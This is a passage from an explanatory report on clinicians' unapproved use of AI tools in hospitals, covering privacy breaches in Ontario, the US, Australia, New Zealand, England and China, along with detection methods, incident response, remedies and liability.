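It is less clear that ignorance of the rules leads to more use. In Carter's survey, 20.5% of nurses didn't know whether their workplace had an AI policy for patient care. They were less likely to use AI than nurses who said there was no policy, so uncertainty may make some people cautious. Others may wrongly assume that a familiar product is safe. In Paubox's *Shadow AI is outpacing healthcare email security*, 75% of IT leaders believed that their staff thought tools like Microsoft Copilot automatically complied with HIPAA.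 Staff may also use AI without knowing it. Wolters Kluwer's chief technology officer told Healthcare Brew that new AI features in workplace software may not be clearly labeled.

### Four uses with different risks

A single figure for unapproved use combines activities that need very different responses from a hospital:

| Use | What leaves the hospital | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks a chatbot about a rare side effect | No patient data | A wrong answer changes the treatment |
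| A doctor pastes a record into a personal account | The patient's details, to a company with no contract to protect them | A privacy breach, or a summary that omits something important |
| A doctor records a visit with an app on a personal phone | The whole conversation, including what relatives say | A privacy breach, a recording the patient never agreed to, or false details in the note |
| A clinic manager builds a script to sort patient lists | Any real records used to build or test it | Leaked data, or an error that affects every list |

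The first use is the best documented. Of the 36 hospitalists who used AI, 32 asked it general clinical questions, such as the causes of a false-positive drug test. Thirty-one used it to list possible diagnoses, and the same number used it to choose tests or treatments. These questions can affect a patient's care without revealing who the patient is, though a question with enough detail may still identify them.

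There is no good estimate of how many clinicians paste patient notes into AI tools or record visits with their own apps. Pungitore and Mosier asked about transcribing visits, but left those answers out of their count of unapproved use because the hospital had an approved tool for the task. Netskope found that regulated data, such as patient records, accounted for 89% of the policy violations involving generative AI in health care, compared with 31% across industries (Tarre). These figures are shares of violations, so they don't show how often violations happen.

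### Tools that staff build themselves

AI coding assistants let people without programming training build working software. Clinical staff build tools this way at 38% of the organizations that Paubox surveyed, and operations or administrative staff do so at 53%. About three-quarters of the organizations had built six or more tools in the past year. Forms or portals for patients had been built at 55%, and connections to the health record at 48%. Most of this work may be approved, since 88% of the organizations described their use of coding assistants as formal and organization-wide.

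Data can leak before a tool is finished. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 93% of leaders said real patient information reaches coding assistants at least some of the time while people build, test or fix software. More than half said AI-written code had contributed to passwords or access keys being left in the code, where anyone with a copy can read them.

A finished tool may also be open to the public. The security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with four popular services, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. The count covers all industries, but the leaks included medical records.

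The finished script may contain no AI, so the person who built it may not think to send it to an AI review committee. It can still harm patients. For example, if a script for scheduling follow-up calls skips everyone without a mobile number, it will miss the same patients every time it runs, and the clinic may not notice until one of them is harmed.

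## Documented cases of tools used without review

Public accounts document harm to privacy from AI tools that entered hospitals without review. None of the accounts described here reports harm to a patient's health, but none describes a systematic search for such harm either. In some cases, one person used a tool without asking anyone, and in others, clinics or hospital executives adopted a tool before the usual checks.

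### Ontario: a transcription tool at liver rounds

On September 23, 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital held online hepatology rounds to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a commercial transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. It then emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven inpatients.

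The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes two gaps that let the tool in:

- **A personal email address.** The physician had joined the meeting group with a private address, against hospital policy, so the invitation went to a calendar that the hospital did not control.
- **An invitation left active.** The meeting organizer did not remove the physician from the invitation, which therefore stayed in that calendar for more than a year.

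In September 2024 the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device. The tool had access to the calendar, found the meeting link and joined the rounds. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa writes that the tool acted as the physician's agent because it attended when the physician did not.

The hospital learned of the breach from the email the tool sent. It canceled the invitation and told all the recipients to delete the message. The breach was still not fully contained when the commissioner's office wrote to the hospital 13 months after the meeting. Of the 65 recipients, 53 had confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital had also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but it got no reply and did not contact the company itself, so Otter.ai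 may still have had a record of the conversation.

Twelve weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent one letter to an estate trustee and put the other in the patient's record because it knew of no trustee.

The hospital then blocked AI scribes such as Otter.ai on its network, added AI to its privacy training, and told staff to check meetings for unapproved tools before discussing patients. The network block would not have prevented this breach, because it works only on site and the tool was on a former physician's own device. The commissioner's office recommended further steps:

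- Ask Otter.ai directly to delete the recording, and have the privacy office make such requests in future breaches.
- Delete the email from the 12 former staff members' hospital accounts, and follow up with anyone who received it at an outside address.
- Audit whether people who leave lose all their access at once, including calendar invitations.
- Use a lobby for every online meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant.
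- Make it clearer that staff must use only hospital-approved devices for hospital work.
- Bring the hospital's AI framework into line with the commissioner's ten components, described earlier.

The lobby addresses this breach most directly because it works even when an invitation is out of date, as long as the host checks the names before admitting participants.

The hospital told the commissioner that it had an AI governance committee that included its privacy office. The letter does not give the committee's start date, but the committee could hardly have stopped this tool, because nobody had proposed using Otter.ai at the hospital. Hospital policy also had little influence over the physician, who had left more than a year earlier. The weaknesses were in how the hospital managed its invitations and departures, which an AI committee would not normally examine. The commissioner's office imposed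 no fine in its letter, but it asked for a progress report by January 27, 2026 and said it could reopen the case.

### Australia and New Zealand: bans on free chatbots

In Perth, Western Australia, a hospital doctor used ChatGPT to write a patient's discharge summary. On May 8, 2023, the South Metropolitan Health Service responded by emailing all staff, telling them to stop using AI tools immediately for any work involving patient information or sensitive information about the service. Paul Forden, the chief executive, said the doctor had entered nothing that identified the patient, according to The Medical Republic's *Ban on bot use when patient data involved*.

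The doctor may not have broken any specific rule on AI. In *ChatGPT warning issued to doctors amid calls for national regulation*, Calafiore (2023) quotes Mark Duncan-Smith, then president of the Australian Medical Association's state branch, as saying the employer had "no protocols or guidelines in place at the time". Duncan-Smith described the doctor's use as more of an experiment than a work tool. But Calafiore reports that the text went into the patient record system, where other clinicians could rely on it. Forden's assurance was about confidentiality, and neither account mentions anyone checking the summary for errors.

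Two months later, Safer Care Victoria's *Advisory* (2023) told staff in the state's public health agencies not to use ChatGPT or similar software for any clinical purpose. The Perth ban would still have allowed a doctor to ask a chatbot about a rare side effect without mentioning a patient, but Victoria's ruled this out if the answer was for use in care.

New Zealand's experience suggests that banning AI tools does not end their use. In September 2023 the national health service, Health New Zealand, told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT for clinical decisions, advice to patients or documentation, because nobody had validated them as safe and effective in health care (McBeth (2023), in *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*). In March 2026 a senior manager sent all mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua Lakes district a memo threatening disciplinary action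 against anyone who used free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to write clinical notes.

The staff's union, the Public Service Association, objected, and its national secretary blamed heavy workloads for the use of these tools (*Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*). The same month, the health minister announced that every emergency department in the country had access to an AI scribe (RNZ, *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments*, 2026). The announcement covered only emergency departments, so mental health staff in Rotorua may have had no such alternative.

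The union's statement reports no privacy breach or harmful note, so the memo is evidence only that managers were worried about the practice. Health New Zealand's more recent guidance is narrower in one respect than its first advice. Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI* reports that staff still must not enter patient information into unapproved tools or use them for clinical decisions, but may use generative AI in other contexts if they take full responsibility.

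### United States and Europe: patient data in public tools

An employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review and had to notify 3,182 patients, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. It included names, record numbers, departments and medications, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026).

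The hospital had the employee delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete the data. Starting October 22, it sent patients letters offering a year of free credit monitoring. The spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers or financial account details, so the more obvious worry is that someone could learn what drugs a patient takes, and credit monitoring does little about that.

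A staff member at the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a mental health facility run by Washington State, repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, uploading patients' names, diagnoses and medications. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, counts 12 patients, and four more in a similar incident at Western State Hospital. Both facilities told the staff involved to delete everything they had uploaded and then close their accounts.

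The third US case involved research at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, where people entered radiology data into AI tools between June 10 and 20, 2026, against the institution's privacy policies. The data included record numbers, exam dates and diagnoses, but no names or contact details. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that Weill Cornell discovered this on September 6, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. It published a notice on November 5, 60 days after the discovery, the longest delay HIPAA allows for notifying patients. Weill Cornell found no sign of misuse, though a hospital has limited ability to check what happens to data on another company's servers.

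The accounts of these three cases mention no fine or court ruling. But they appeared within weeks of the notices, and a regulator's investigation usually takes much longer.

Interviews in Europe suggest that similar uploads happen without any public notice. In November 2026, the researcher Júlia Keserű published an investigation based on interviews with more than 50 hospital employees, academics and patient advocates. 商傳媒's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, reports that clinicians in public hospitals entered identifiable patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini for help with diagnosis and notes. Hospital managers struggled to comply with EU rules because they found them complicated and contradictory, and European start-ups had trouble getting their tools into public hospitals. The interviews support the view that staff turn to public chatbots partly because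 they have no approved tool, but they can't show how common the practice is.

### England: scribes that did not meet national standards

In April 2025 the UK government and NHS England encouraged the use of AI scribes. The government's *AI doctors’ assistant to speed up appointments a ‘gamechanger’* promoted interim trial results that showed a large reduction in paperwork. NHS England published its guidance on April 27, which included the standards scribes had to meet.

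Six weeks later, on June 9, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned the NHS in a letter that some scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice" although they did not comply. He also warned that suppliers were approaching NHS organizations directly and that many had not met basic governance standards, according to Sky News (2025), which obtained the letter. He ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with such suppliers. The trust, the general practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant scribe, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

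BusinessCloud reports that NHS staff often used these scribes on free trials or without formal commissioning. A free trial involves no purchase, so a trust that relies on its purchasing staff to catch AI tools may miss it.

Essex LMC, which represents family doctors, told practices that the data protection assessment many of them knew about would not be enough on its own to meet the standards. They also needed a clinical safety assessment under DCB0160, and the supplier had to provide evidence such as an independent test of whether attackers could break in. The public accounts do not show which of these checks each scribe had missed.

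Earlier in 2025, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said he had heard "down the pub" that clinicians were using scribes before their trust or practice had adopted them. He did not encourage this, but took it as a sign that staff wanted change.

Doctors' representatives thought NHS England was asking too much of local organizations. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Sky News that family doctors lacked the technical knowledge to assess the products and wanted NHS England to check them. SSLMCs, another body for family doctors, advised practices to seek assurance from their regional health boards, but noted that many boards could not yet provide it consistently. It also thought that expecting every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer was unrealistic. The criticism is fair for small practices, which had legal duties they could not carry out alone and often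 had nobody to share them with. It is less persuasive for a large hospital trust, which should already have a safety officer for its other IT systems.

NHS England later opened a self-certified registry, which listed 19 suppliers at launch (NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026)). NHS England did not provide the independent checks that Wrigley wanted.

Under the device rules as changed in July 2026, a scribe whose only failing in 2025 was lacking the Class I registration then required might now comply, but a trust that had skipped the safety case or the data protection assessment would still be in breach.

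The warning is good evidence that unapproved scribes were in use. Price-Forbes named risks to clinical safety, data protection and finances, but the published accounts of the letter describe no injury or data leak and do not include the number of trusts, products or patients involved, so the warning is poor evidence of the scribes' effects.

### China: DeepSeek in hundreds of hospitals

In China, hospital management often adopted AI before it was reviewed. DeepSeek released its language model R1 on January 20, 2025. By early March, at least 300 hospitals had started using the company's models for diagnosis and decision support, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025). By comparison, the silent trial of a length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street took six months.

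Some doctors and researchers welcomed the speed. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in a medical journal, reports a 40-fold increase in patient follow-up efficiency. That figure measures how much work staff can do, not whether the follow-up was correct.

According to The Wire China, a group of Chinese scholars called the adoption of DeepSeek's models "too fast, too soon" in a commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and warned that it had outpaced regulation. They were particularly concerned that the models produce plausible but false statements, which could put patients at risk if doctors relied too much on the models.

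The best evidence on testing comes from a peer-reviewed study, *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, which looked at public information from China's top 100 hospitals. It found 58 deployed models and checked what the hospitals had disclosed about each:

| What the hospital disclosed | Models | Share of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| That it had assessed the model before deployment | 21 | 36% |
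| The results of an assessment | 13 | 22% |
| Possible risks and measures against them | 5 | 9% |

The hospitals may have tested the other 37 models without announcing it. But these are leading hospitals with more specialists than most, so they should find it easiest to test a model and publish the results.

Reliance on hospitals' announcements also limits other studies of the rollout. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* took most of its information from hospitals' official accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app. Outside the top 20 hospitals, it studied the first ten to adopt DeepSeek at each of nine levels of hospital. This sample can show how early adopters described their plans, but not what share of hospitals used DeepSeek or how often the model made mistakes.

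Many hospitals had started deploying DeepSeek before March 29, when two groups of legal and medical experts published a consensus on how hospitals should deploy it, almost ten weeks after the release of R1 (*Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*). China already had rules and guidelines for medical AI, including principles for registering AI medical devices, and the consensus added advice on this kind of deployment.

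Unlike in the Ontario breach, hospital leaders in the Chinese rollout knew about the tool and chose it. Where they approved it without testing it locally, their failing was similar to that of the Veterans Health Administration, which gave its staff chat tools without the safeguards it required for a scribe. Running DeepSeek's open models on a hospital's own servers would help protect privacy, but the hospital would still need to test their accuracy.

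### The cases compared

| Case | Who brought the tool in | What was missing | How it came to light | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, 2023 | One doctor | Approval; reportedly also any rules on AI | Not reported | None |
| Ontario, 2024 | A former physician | Approval; removal of access after departure | The tool's email to 65 people | Privacy of 7 patients |
| China, 2025 | Hospital management | A disclosed assessment for 37 of 58 models | Hospitals' own announcements | None |
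| England, 2025 | Clinicians and NHS organizations, approached by suppliers | Compliance with NHS standards | NHS England's warning | None |
| Rotorua, 2026 | Individual staff, according to the union | Approval | A manager's memo | None |
| Lake Burien and Western State, 2026 | Individual staff | Approval | Not reported | Privacy of 16 patients |
| Weill Cornell, 2026 | People doing research | Patients' permission; compliance with privacy policy | Not reported | Privacy; no names disclosed |
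| Johns Hopkins Bayview, 2026 | One employee | Approval | Internal review | Privacy of 3,182 patients |

The number of patients affected depends more on what staff upload than on how often they use a tool. One spreadsheet exposed data on 3,182 people at Bayview, while repeated use of ChatGPT at Lake Burien exposed data on 12. A hospital that counts only how many staff visit a chatbot could miss its largest risk.

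Hospitals sometimes discovered these uses by luck. The Ontario hospital learned of the recording because Otter.ai sent a summary to everyone on the invitation, and it might never have known if the tool had sent the summary only to the account holder. Bayview's discovery is more encouraging because the hospital's own review found the upload.

A review committee would have helped most in England and China, where organizations had a decision to make and could have asked for evidence first. It could have done less about a doctor who used ChatGPT on their own. In those cases, the hospital needed clear rules, control over where patient data could go, and an approved tool for the same task. When the Perth service issued its ban, it was testing automated dictation software but had not yet offered it across its hospitals.

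### Why harm to health may go unrecorded

The documented harm in these cases is to privacy, because patients lost control over who had their information. None of the accounts reports that anyone misused it. The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that the tools were clinically safe, because it is much harder to trace an injury to a tool than to trace an upload.

A privacy breach happens as soon as the data leaves the hospital, and the law specifies whom the hospital must notify. To trace an injury to a chatbot, someone has to know that the chatbot wrote the note, find the error, show that a clinician relied on it, and rule out the patient's illness as the cause. If an AI-written discharge summary omits a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke a month later, the family doctor may have no reason to suspect that AI wrote the summary.

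Hospitals also tend to investigate these incidents as privacy breaches. The public accounts of Lake Burien list what the staff member uploaded, but not whether the resulting case summaries were accurate. In the UC Davis test, 5.3% of scribe drafts contained a serious error. If ChatGPT made such errors at the same rate, and the staff member drafted one summary for each of the 12 patients, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one draft contained one:

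1 − 0.947^12 = 0.48

The true rate could be higher or lower, since this was a different tool and a different task. The staff member may also have corrected any errors. But the calculation shows that checking 12 summaries would have been worthwhile and would have taken a clinician far less time than the privacy investigation took.

Bayview had its employee delete the prompt and the whole conversation, which was a reasonable way to limit the exposure of patient data but also deleted the tool's answers. Unless the hospital saved a secure copy first, nobody can now determine whether a wrong answer affected a patient's care.

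The threat of punishment may also discourage staff from reporting errors. If a nurse in Rotorua found a dangerous error in a note written with ChatGPT, reporting the cause would mean admitting to a disciplinary offense or accusing a colleague of one. The nurse could instead correct the note without reporting the cause. A fall in reported incidents after a ban could therefore mean that staff had stopped using the tools, or that they were still using them but not reporting the errors.

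Injuries from tools that management has approved can be just as hard to identify. When a doctor follows a wrong suggestion from DeepSeek, the record shows the doctor's decision, and an investigator may treat it as an ordinary mistake. A hospital can't tell whether such mistakes became more common after the rollout if it never measured how often its doctors made them before.

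## Finding unapproved tools and deciding what to do with them

A hospital can look for unapproved tools in its computer and spending records, or it can ask staff what they use. It needs to do both, because a doctor who uses a tool on their own phone over a mobile network leaves almost no trace in hospital records. It also has to keep looking. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on unapproved AI in critical infrastructure, cites industry reports that unapproved tools often stay in use for long periods.

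### Where to look

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Hospital computers that connect to known AI services | Phones on mobile networks, home computers, and AI models that run on the computer itself |
| Login records | Outside apps that staff have connected to a hospital account or calendar | Accounts opened with a private email address |
| Software inventories | Installed programs and browser extensions | Websites, and short scripts that need no installation |
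| Purchasing and expense records | Subscriptions that a department pays for or a doctor claims back | Free tools and free trials |
| Meeting participant lists | Transcription tools that join as a participant | Apps that record through a laptop's microphone without joining |
| Department surveys | Use on personal devices, and the reasons for it | Staff who don't reply or won't admit it |
| Declaration periods without punishment | Tools that staff would otherwise hide | Staff who don't trust the promise |

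Network records are incomplete even for the hospital's own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that they show an encrypted connection, often through a delivery network that unrelated services share, but not which program opened it. The paper tests a free detector that looks for AI agents on the Windows computer itself. In a trial with 12 artificial agents on one workstation, the detector found each agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that was active only occasionally in about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, the chance of missing that agent all through an eight-hour day would be (2/3)^8, or about 4%. Nobody has reported a test of the detector in a hospital, and it can't check phones.

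The chief technology officer of Wolters Kluwer's health division told Healthcare Brew that IT teams should regularly audit browser extensions and integrations, especially any that could expose patient data. Approved tools need checking too. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analyzed chat logs and found clinical questions in a tool meant for other work. Connection records could not have revealed those questions.

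Surveys work best if they ask about tasks. "How do you write your clinic letters?" will probably get more honest answers than "Do you use unauthorized AI?" In a Digital Health Insights article on the Wolters Kluwer survey, a journalist suggests an amnesty period, in which staff report their tools and get advice on approved alternatives, but gives no results from a hospital that has tried it. A hospital that offers an amnesty can promise not to discipline staff for use they declare, but it can't promise to hide a privacy breach from patients or a regulator.

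Comparing two methods gives a rough idea of how many tools neither has found. Suppose network records reveal 30 tools, a survey reveals 20, and 12 are on both lists. The hospital knows of 38 tools. The survey found 12 of the 30 tools in the network records, or 40%, so its 20 tools may be about 40% of the total:

20 ÷ 0.40 = 50

About 12 tools would then still be unknown. This assumes the survey is equally good at finding every kind of tool. If people who use AI on their phones are less willing to admit it, the true number is higher.

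### What to do when a tool turns up

The hospital should respond in this order:

1. **Stop further exposure.** Staff stop using the tool, and IT disconnects it from calendars, email and the health record.
2. **Establish what data went where.** The privacy office lists the patients, the type of data, the companies that received it and anyone who shared the account.
3. **Ask the vendor directly for deletion,** and get the answer in writing.
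4. **Decide on notification** of patients and regulators.
5. **Check the records the tool helped write.**
6. **Refuse the tool, replace it or send it to review.**

Before asking the vendor to delete the recordings, transcripts and drafts, the hospital should copy them to its own secure storage for the record check. The vendor may not release them to a hospital that isn't its customer, so the person who opened the account may have to export them while a privacy officer watches.

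The hospital should make the deletion request itself rather than leave it to the account holder, as happened in the Ontario case. Essex LMC's template letter is meant for practices considering a scribe, but its questions also suit one already in use. They include how long the supplier keeps recordings and transcripts, where it keeps them, how it deletes them on request, and whether it uses patient data to train AI.

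The deadline for reporting a data breach depends on where the hospital is. Under HIPAA, a US hospital must treat an unauthorized disclosure as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also report breaches affecting 500 or more people to HHS within the same period, but it can report smaller ones yearly. In the UK and the EU, a hospital has 72 hours from learning of a breach to report it to the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the hospital must also tell them without undue delay.

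An ethics board's approval of a study doesn't remove these duties. Loma Linda University Health (2026) in California posted a notice on July 27, 2026, saying that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on May 25 during an approved research study. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and details of orthopedic care. The notice came 63 days after the upload, but HIPAA's deadline runs from when the hospital discovered the breach, or should have discovered it, and the notice doesn't give that date.

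### A clinic that used a free scribe for six weeks

Suppose a manager learns that the doctors in one clinic have used a free AI scribe to record 400 visits over six weeks and pasted its drafts into the health record. The hospital has no contract with the vendor.

| | Privacy | Patient records | The tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First day** | Record the time of discovery; copy everything in the account to secure storage | List the 400 visits; check the notes of patients who have a procedure or new treatment in the next few days | Doctors go back to typing; the account stays open only until the copy is complete |
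| **First week** | Send the vendor questions and a deletion request; in the UK or EU, decide within 72 hours whether to report | Check all high-risk notes and a random sample of the rest | Ask the doctors what they needed; ask other clinics whether they use it |
| **First month** | Write to patients if required; chase the vendor for confirmation | Correct errors and warn anyone who relied on them; check the remaining notes if the sample contained a serious error | Decide whether to refuse, replace or review it |

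The privacy office also has to find out whether patients knew about the recordings. Some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so the clinic may have broken a second law. If the vendor's standard terms include a business associate agreement, the hospital's lawyers have to decide whether a doctor who clicked "accept" had the authority to sign it for the hospital.

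High-risk notes are those with a new or changed drug, an allergy, a referral or a test result that needs follow-up. Suppose 80 of 400 notes are high-risk. A clinician who did not write the notes checks all 80 and a random 100 of the other 320. Errors in the two groups need to be counted separately, because errors in the high-risk notes don't show how common errors are in the rest.

In the UC Davis test described earlier, 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error. At that rate, about 17 of the 320 notes would have one, and a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only three of the 320 had a serious error, the sample would miss all three about a third of the time:

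(220 × 219 × 218) ÷ (320 × 319 × 318) = 0.32

A sample with no serious errors therefore doesn't show that the rest of the clinic's notes are free of them. By the same calculation, as many as seven of the 220 unchecked notes could still contain one. At ten minutes a note, the first 180 notes take 30 hours and the other 220 take about 37 more. A hospital that can spare a clinician for another week should check them all, even if the sample has no serious errors, because the aim is to find the patients at risk, not just to estimate an error rate.

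The check is much weaker if the scribe has already deleted its recordings. A reviewer reading only the note can spot a contradiction but not a missing allergy. The reviewer can also compare the note with prescriptions, test orders and the allergy list, and phone the patients whose visits carried the most risk. The doctors' memories will help with visits from the last few days but not much with visits from six weeks ago.

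When the reviewer finds an error, the clinic adds a dated correction without erasing the original, and tells anyone who received a letter based on the uncorrected note. IT staff should also tag all 400 notes as drafted with this scribe, so they can find them if someone discovers a fault later.

*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a study of 27 unapproved IT systems that organizations had discovered. Some organizations phased the system out or replaced it, while others kept it and had the IT department or the business unit manage it. The clinic has the same choices. If the hospital already has an approved scribe that suits the clinic, the doctors can switch within days. If it doesn't, the clinic can submit a request for the free scribe or another one. The six weeks of use show that the doctors want help with their notes, but they don't count as a pilot because nobody set measures or a comparison in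 advance. If the committee refuses the scribe, the register should include the reason.

### Preventing a repeat

Nobody appears to have measured unapproved use in a hospital before and after introducing any of the usual remedies, so the evidence for them is indirect.

| Remedy | What it can do | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops access or uploads from hospital computers | Doctors' accounts; a theoretical model | Personal devices |
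| Training | Explains which tools and data the rules cover | Hospitals' own statements, without measured effects | Staff may know the rules but lack an alternative |
| Discipline | Deters some staff | Opinion, and a small interview study outside health care | Discourages reporting |
| Approved alternative | Gives staff a safer tool for the same task | Usage figures from one hospital; traffic data from a security vendor | Many staff may never use it |
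| Faster approval | Shortens the wait that tempts staff to go around the committee | Opinion | May reduce testing |

Blocking can be broad or narrow. In June 2026, Israel's health ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on computers connected to government hospital networks. Hadar (2026), in *Israel blocks public AI tools on government hospital computers*, attributes the block to cyber risks and possible leaks of patient data. USA Health, a hospital system in Alabama, has a narrower control that blocks uploads to such services when the uploads appear to contain patient information. This control works only on machines USA Health owns.

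Days after the Israeli block, a follow-up article, *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (2026), quoted a hospital doctor who uses chatbots on a personal laptop at work. Shahar Shelly, who directs neurology at Rambam hospital in Haifa, said the block's effect on doctors who want these tools was "close to zero". These are opinions rather than measurements, and the doctor with the laptop described writing presentations and grant applications, not uploading patient data. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a mathematical model in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline measures did. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how staff behave, so it can't show what happens in a hospital.

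Training has to be specific. The Ontario physician whose transcription tool recorded the liver meeting had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but it didn't cover AI, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *HIPAA Highlights* (2026) names one secure chat tool that staff must use for any patient information. Such clarity seems unusual. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 30% of clinicians and just over 40% of administrators thought their organization communicated its AI policies clearly. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients*, the hospital reinforced its training after the breach and taught staff more about approved tools, but it is too early to see an effect.

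An approved chat tool may attract fewer staff than managers expect. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 14 months of a secure chatbot at Boston Children's Hospital. All of the roughly 15,800 employees could request access, but only 2,149 did, and 1,134 (about 7% of the workforce) used it. Of the 142 people who explained why they hadn't started or had stopped, 51% lacked time to explore it, 22% couldn't work out how to use it and 9% found it too tedious to access. Far fewer wanted better answers or more features.

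The study didn't measure unapproved use, so we don't know whether the other 93% used public chatbots or no AI at all. Some non-users said they already had another AI platform or didn't need one that could handle patient data. The security vendor Netskope's figures, described earlier, are more encouraging, since personal accounts became less common as managed accounts spread. But hospitals may have introduced blocking and training in the same year, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the approved tools.

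The hospital could improve its chances by letting all staff use the tool without a request form, linking it to the health record and showing each department how to use it for a common task. A general chatbot would be a poor substitute for the clinic's free scribe because it doesn't record visits.

Faster approval addresses a different cause of unapproved use, the wait for a decision. The fast tracks at Stanford and Duke show that reviews can be shorter, but neither institution has shown that shorter reviews reduce unapproved use. A committee could at least give each requester a decision date and an approved tool to use in the meantime.

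### How strictly to enforce the rules

The case for a strict ban is strongest for bulk data. A spreadsheet like the one at Johns Hopkins Bayview, which covered 3,182 patients, is more likely to be on a hospital computer than on a phone, so a block could have stopped the upload. Shelly also accepts that the Israeli block prevents attackers from using these tools to break into the hospital's network. A clear ban is easier to explain than a list of exceptions, and it protects patients who never agreed to share their data with an AI company.

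A ban on unapproved tools may push their use onto personal devices, where the hospital has no logs and can't check the notes. Petersson and colleagues argue against relying on prohibition alone, because the Swedish doctors they studied used unapproved tools to fill real gaps in their hospitals' systems. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants described using AI on a personal laptop to get around an employer's ban, partly because they feared that working without it would make them slower. Clinicians have different pressures and stronger privacy duties, so the study shows only that some people respond to bans this way.

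Tolerating unapproved tools keeps their use visible, but can also make it seem acceptable. One participant in the same study, who sometimes manages other staff, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues who seemed to use AI responsibly. A senior doctor who does this in a hospital teaches trainees that the rule is optional, and nobody checks whether their notes are accurate.

The better policy is to be strict about patient data and lenient with staff who report using unapproved tools. The hospital blocks uploads of patient data to unapproved services and bans recording with personal apps. It lets staff ask general questions that reveal nothing about a patient if they check the answers in a trusted source. It helps staff who report their own use and disciplines those who conceal it or continue after a warning. This recommendation is a judgment, because no hospital has published a comparison of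 strict and lenient enforcement.

### Who is liable

None of the cases described here has led to a reported court ruling on an injury from an unapproved AI tool, so the general rules on negligence and privacy apply for now.

**United States.** HIPAA places its main duties on the hospital, and HHS can penalize the hospital for what its staff do at work. A person who knowingly discloses patient information in violation of HIPAA can also face criminal charges. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, though they may have a claim under state law. A malpractice claim depends on whether the clinician met the accepted standard of care. A patient's lawyer may use a breach of the hospital's AI policy as evidence of negligence, but the breach alone doesn't prove it. A hospital is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employee broke a rule. Many hospital doctors are not employees,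 and a claim against the hospital over their negligence may depend on whether it supervised them properly or presented them to patients as its own.

In England, Essex LMC tells family doctors that "the deploying organisation or individual user" is liable for a scribe that fails NHS standards, but it doesn't explain how a court would divide that liability. In a hospital, the patient would normally claim against the trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence and has NHS indemnity cover. The trust could still discipline the doctor, and the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, could investigate. Knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without the trust's consent can also be a criminal offense.

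In its new training, the Ontario hospital warns staff that a privacy breach can lead to fines of up to $200,000 for a person and $1 million for an organization, as well as a report to the professional regulator. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario asked the hospital to add that the province can also impose administrative penalties. Most Canadian hospital doctors are independent practitioners with their own liability protection, so a patient injured by a doctor's mistake would usually claim against the doctor. The hospital is liable for the mistakes of nurses and other employees, and for failures in its own systems.

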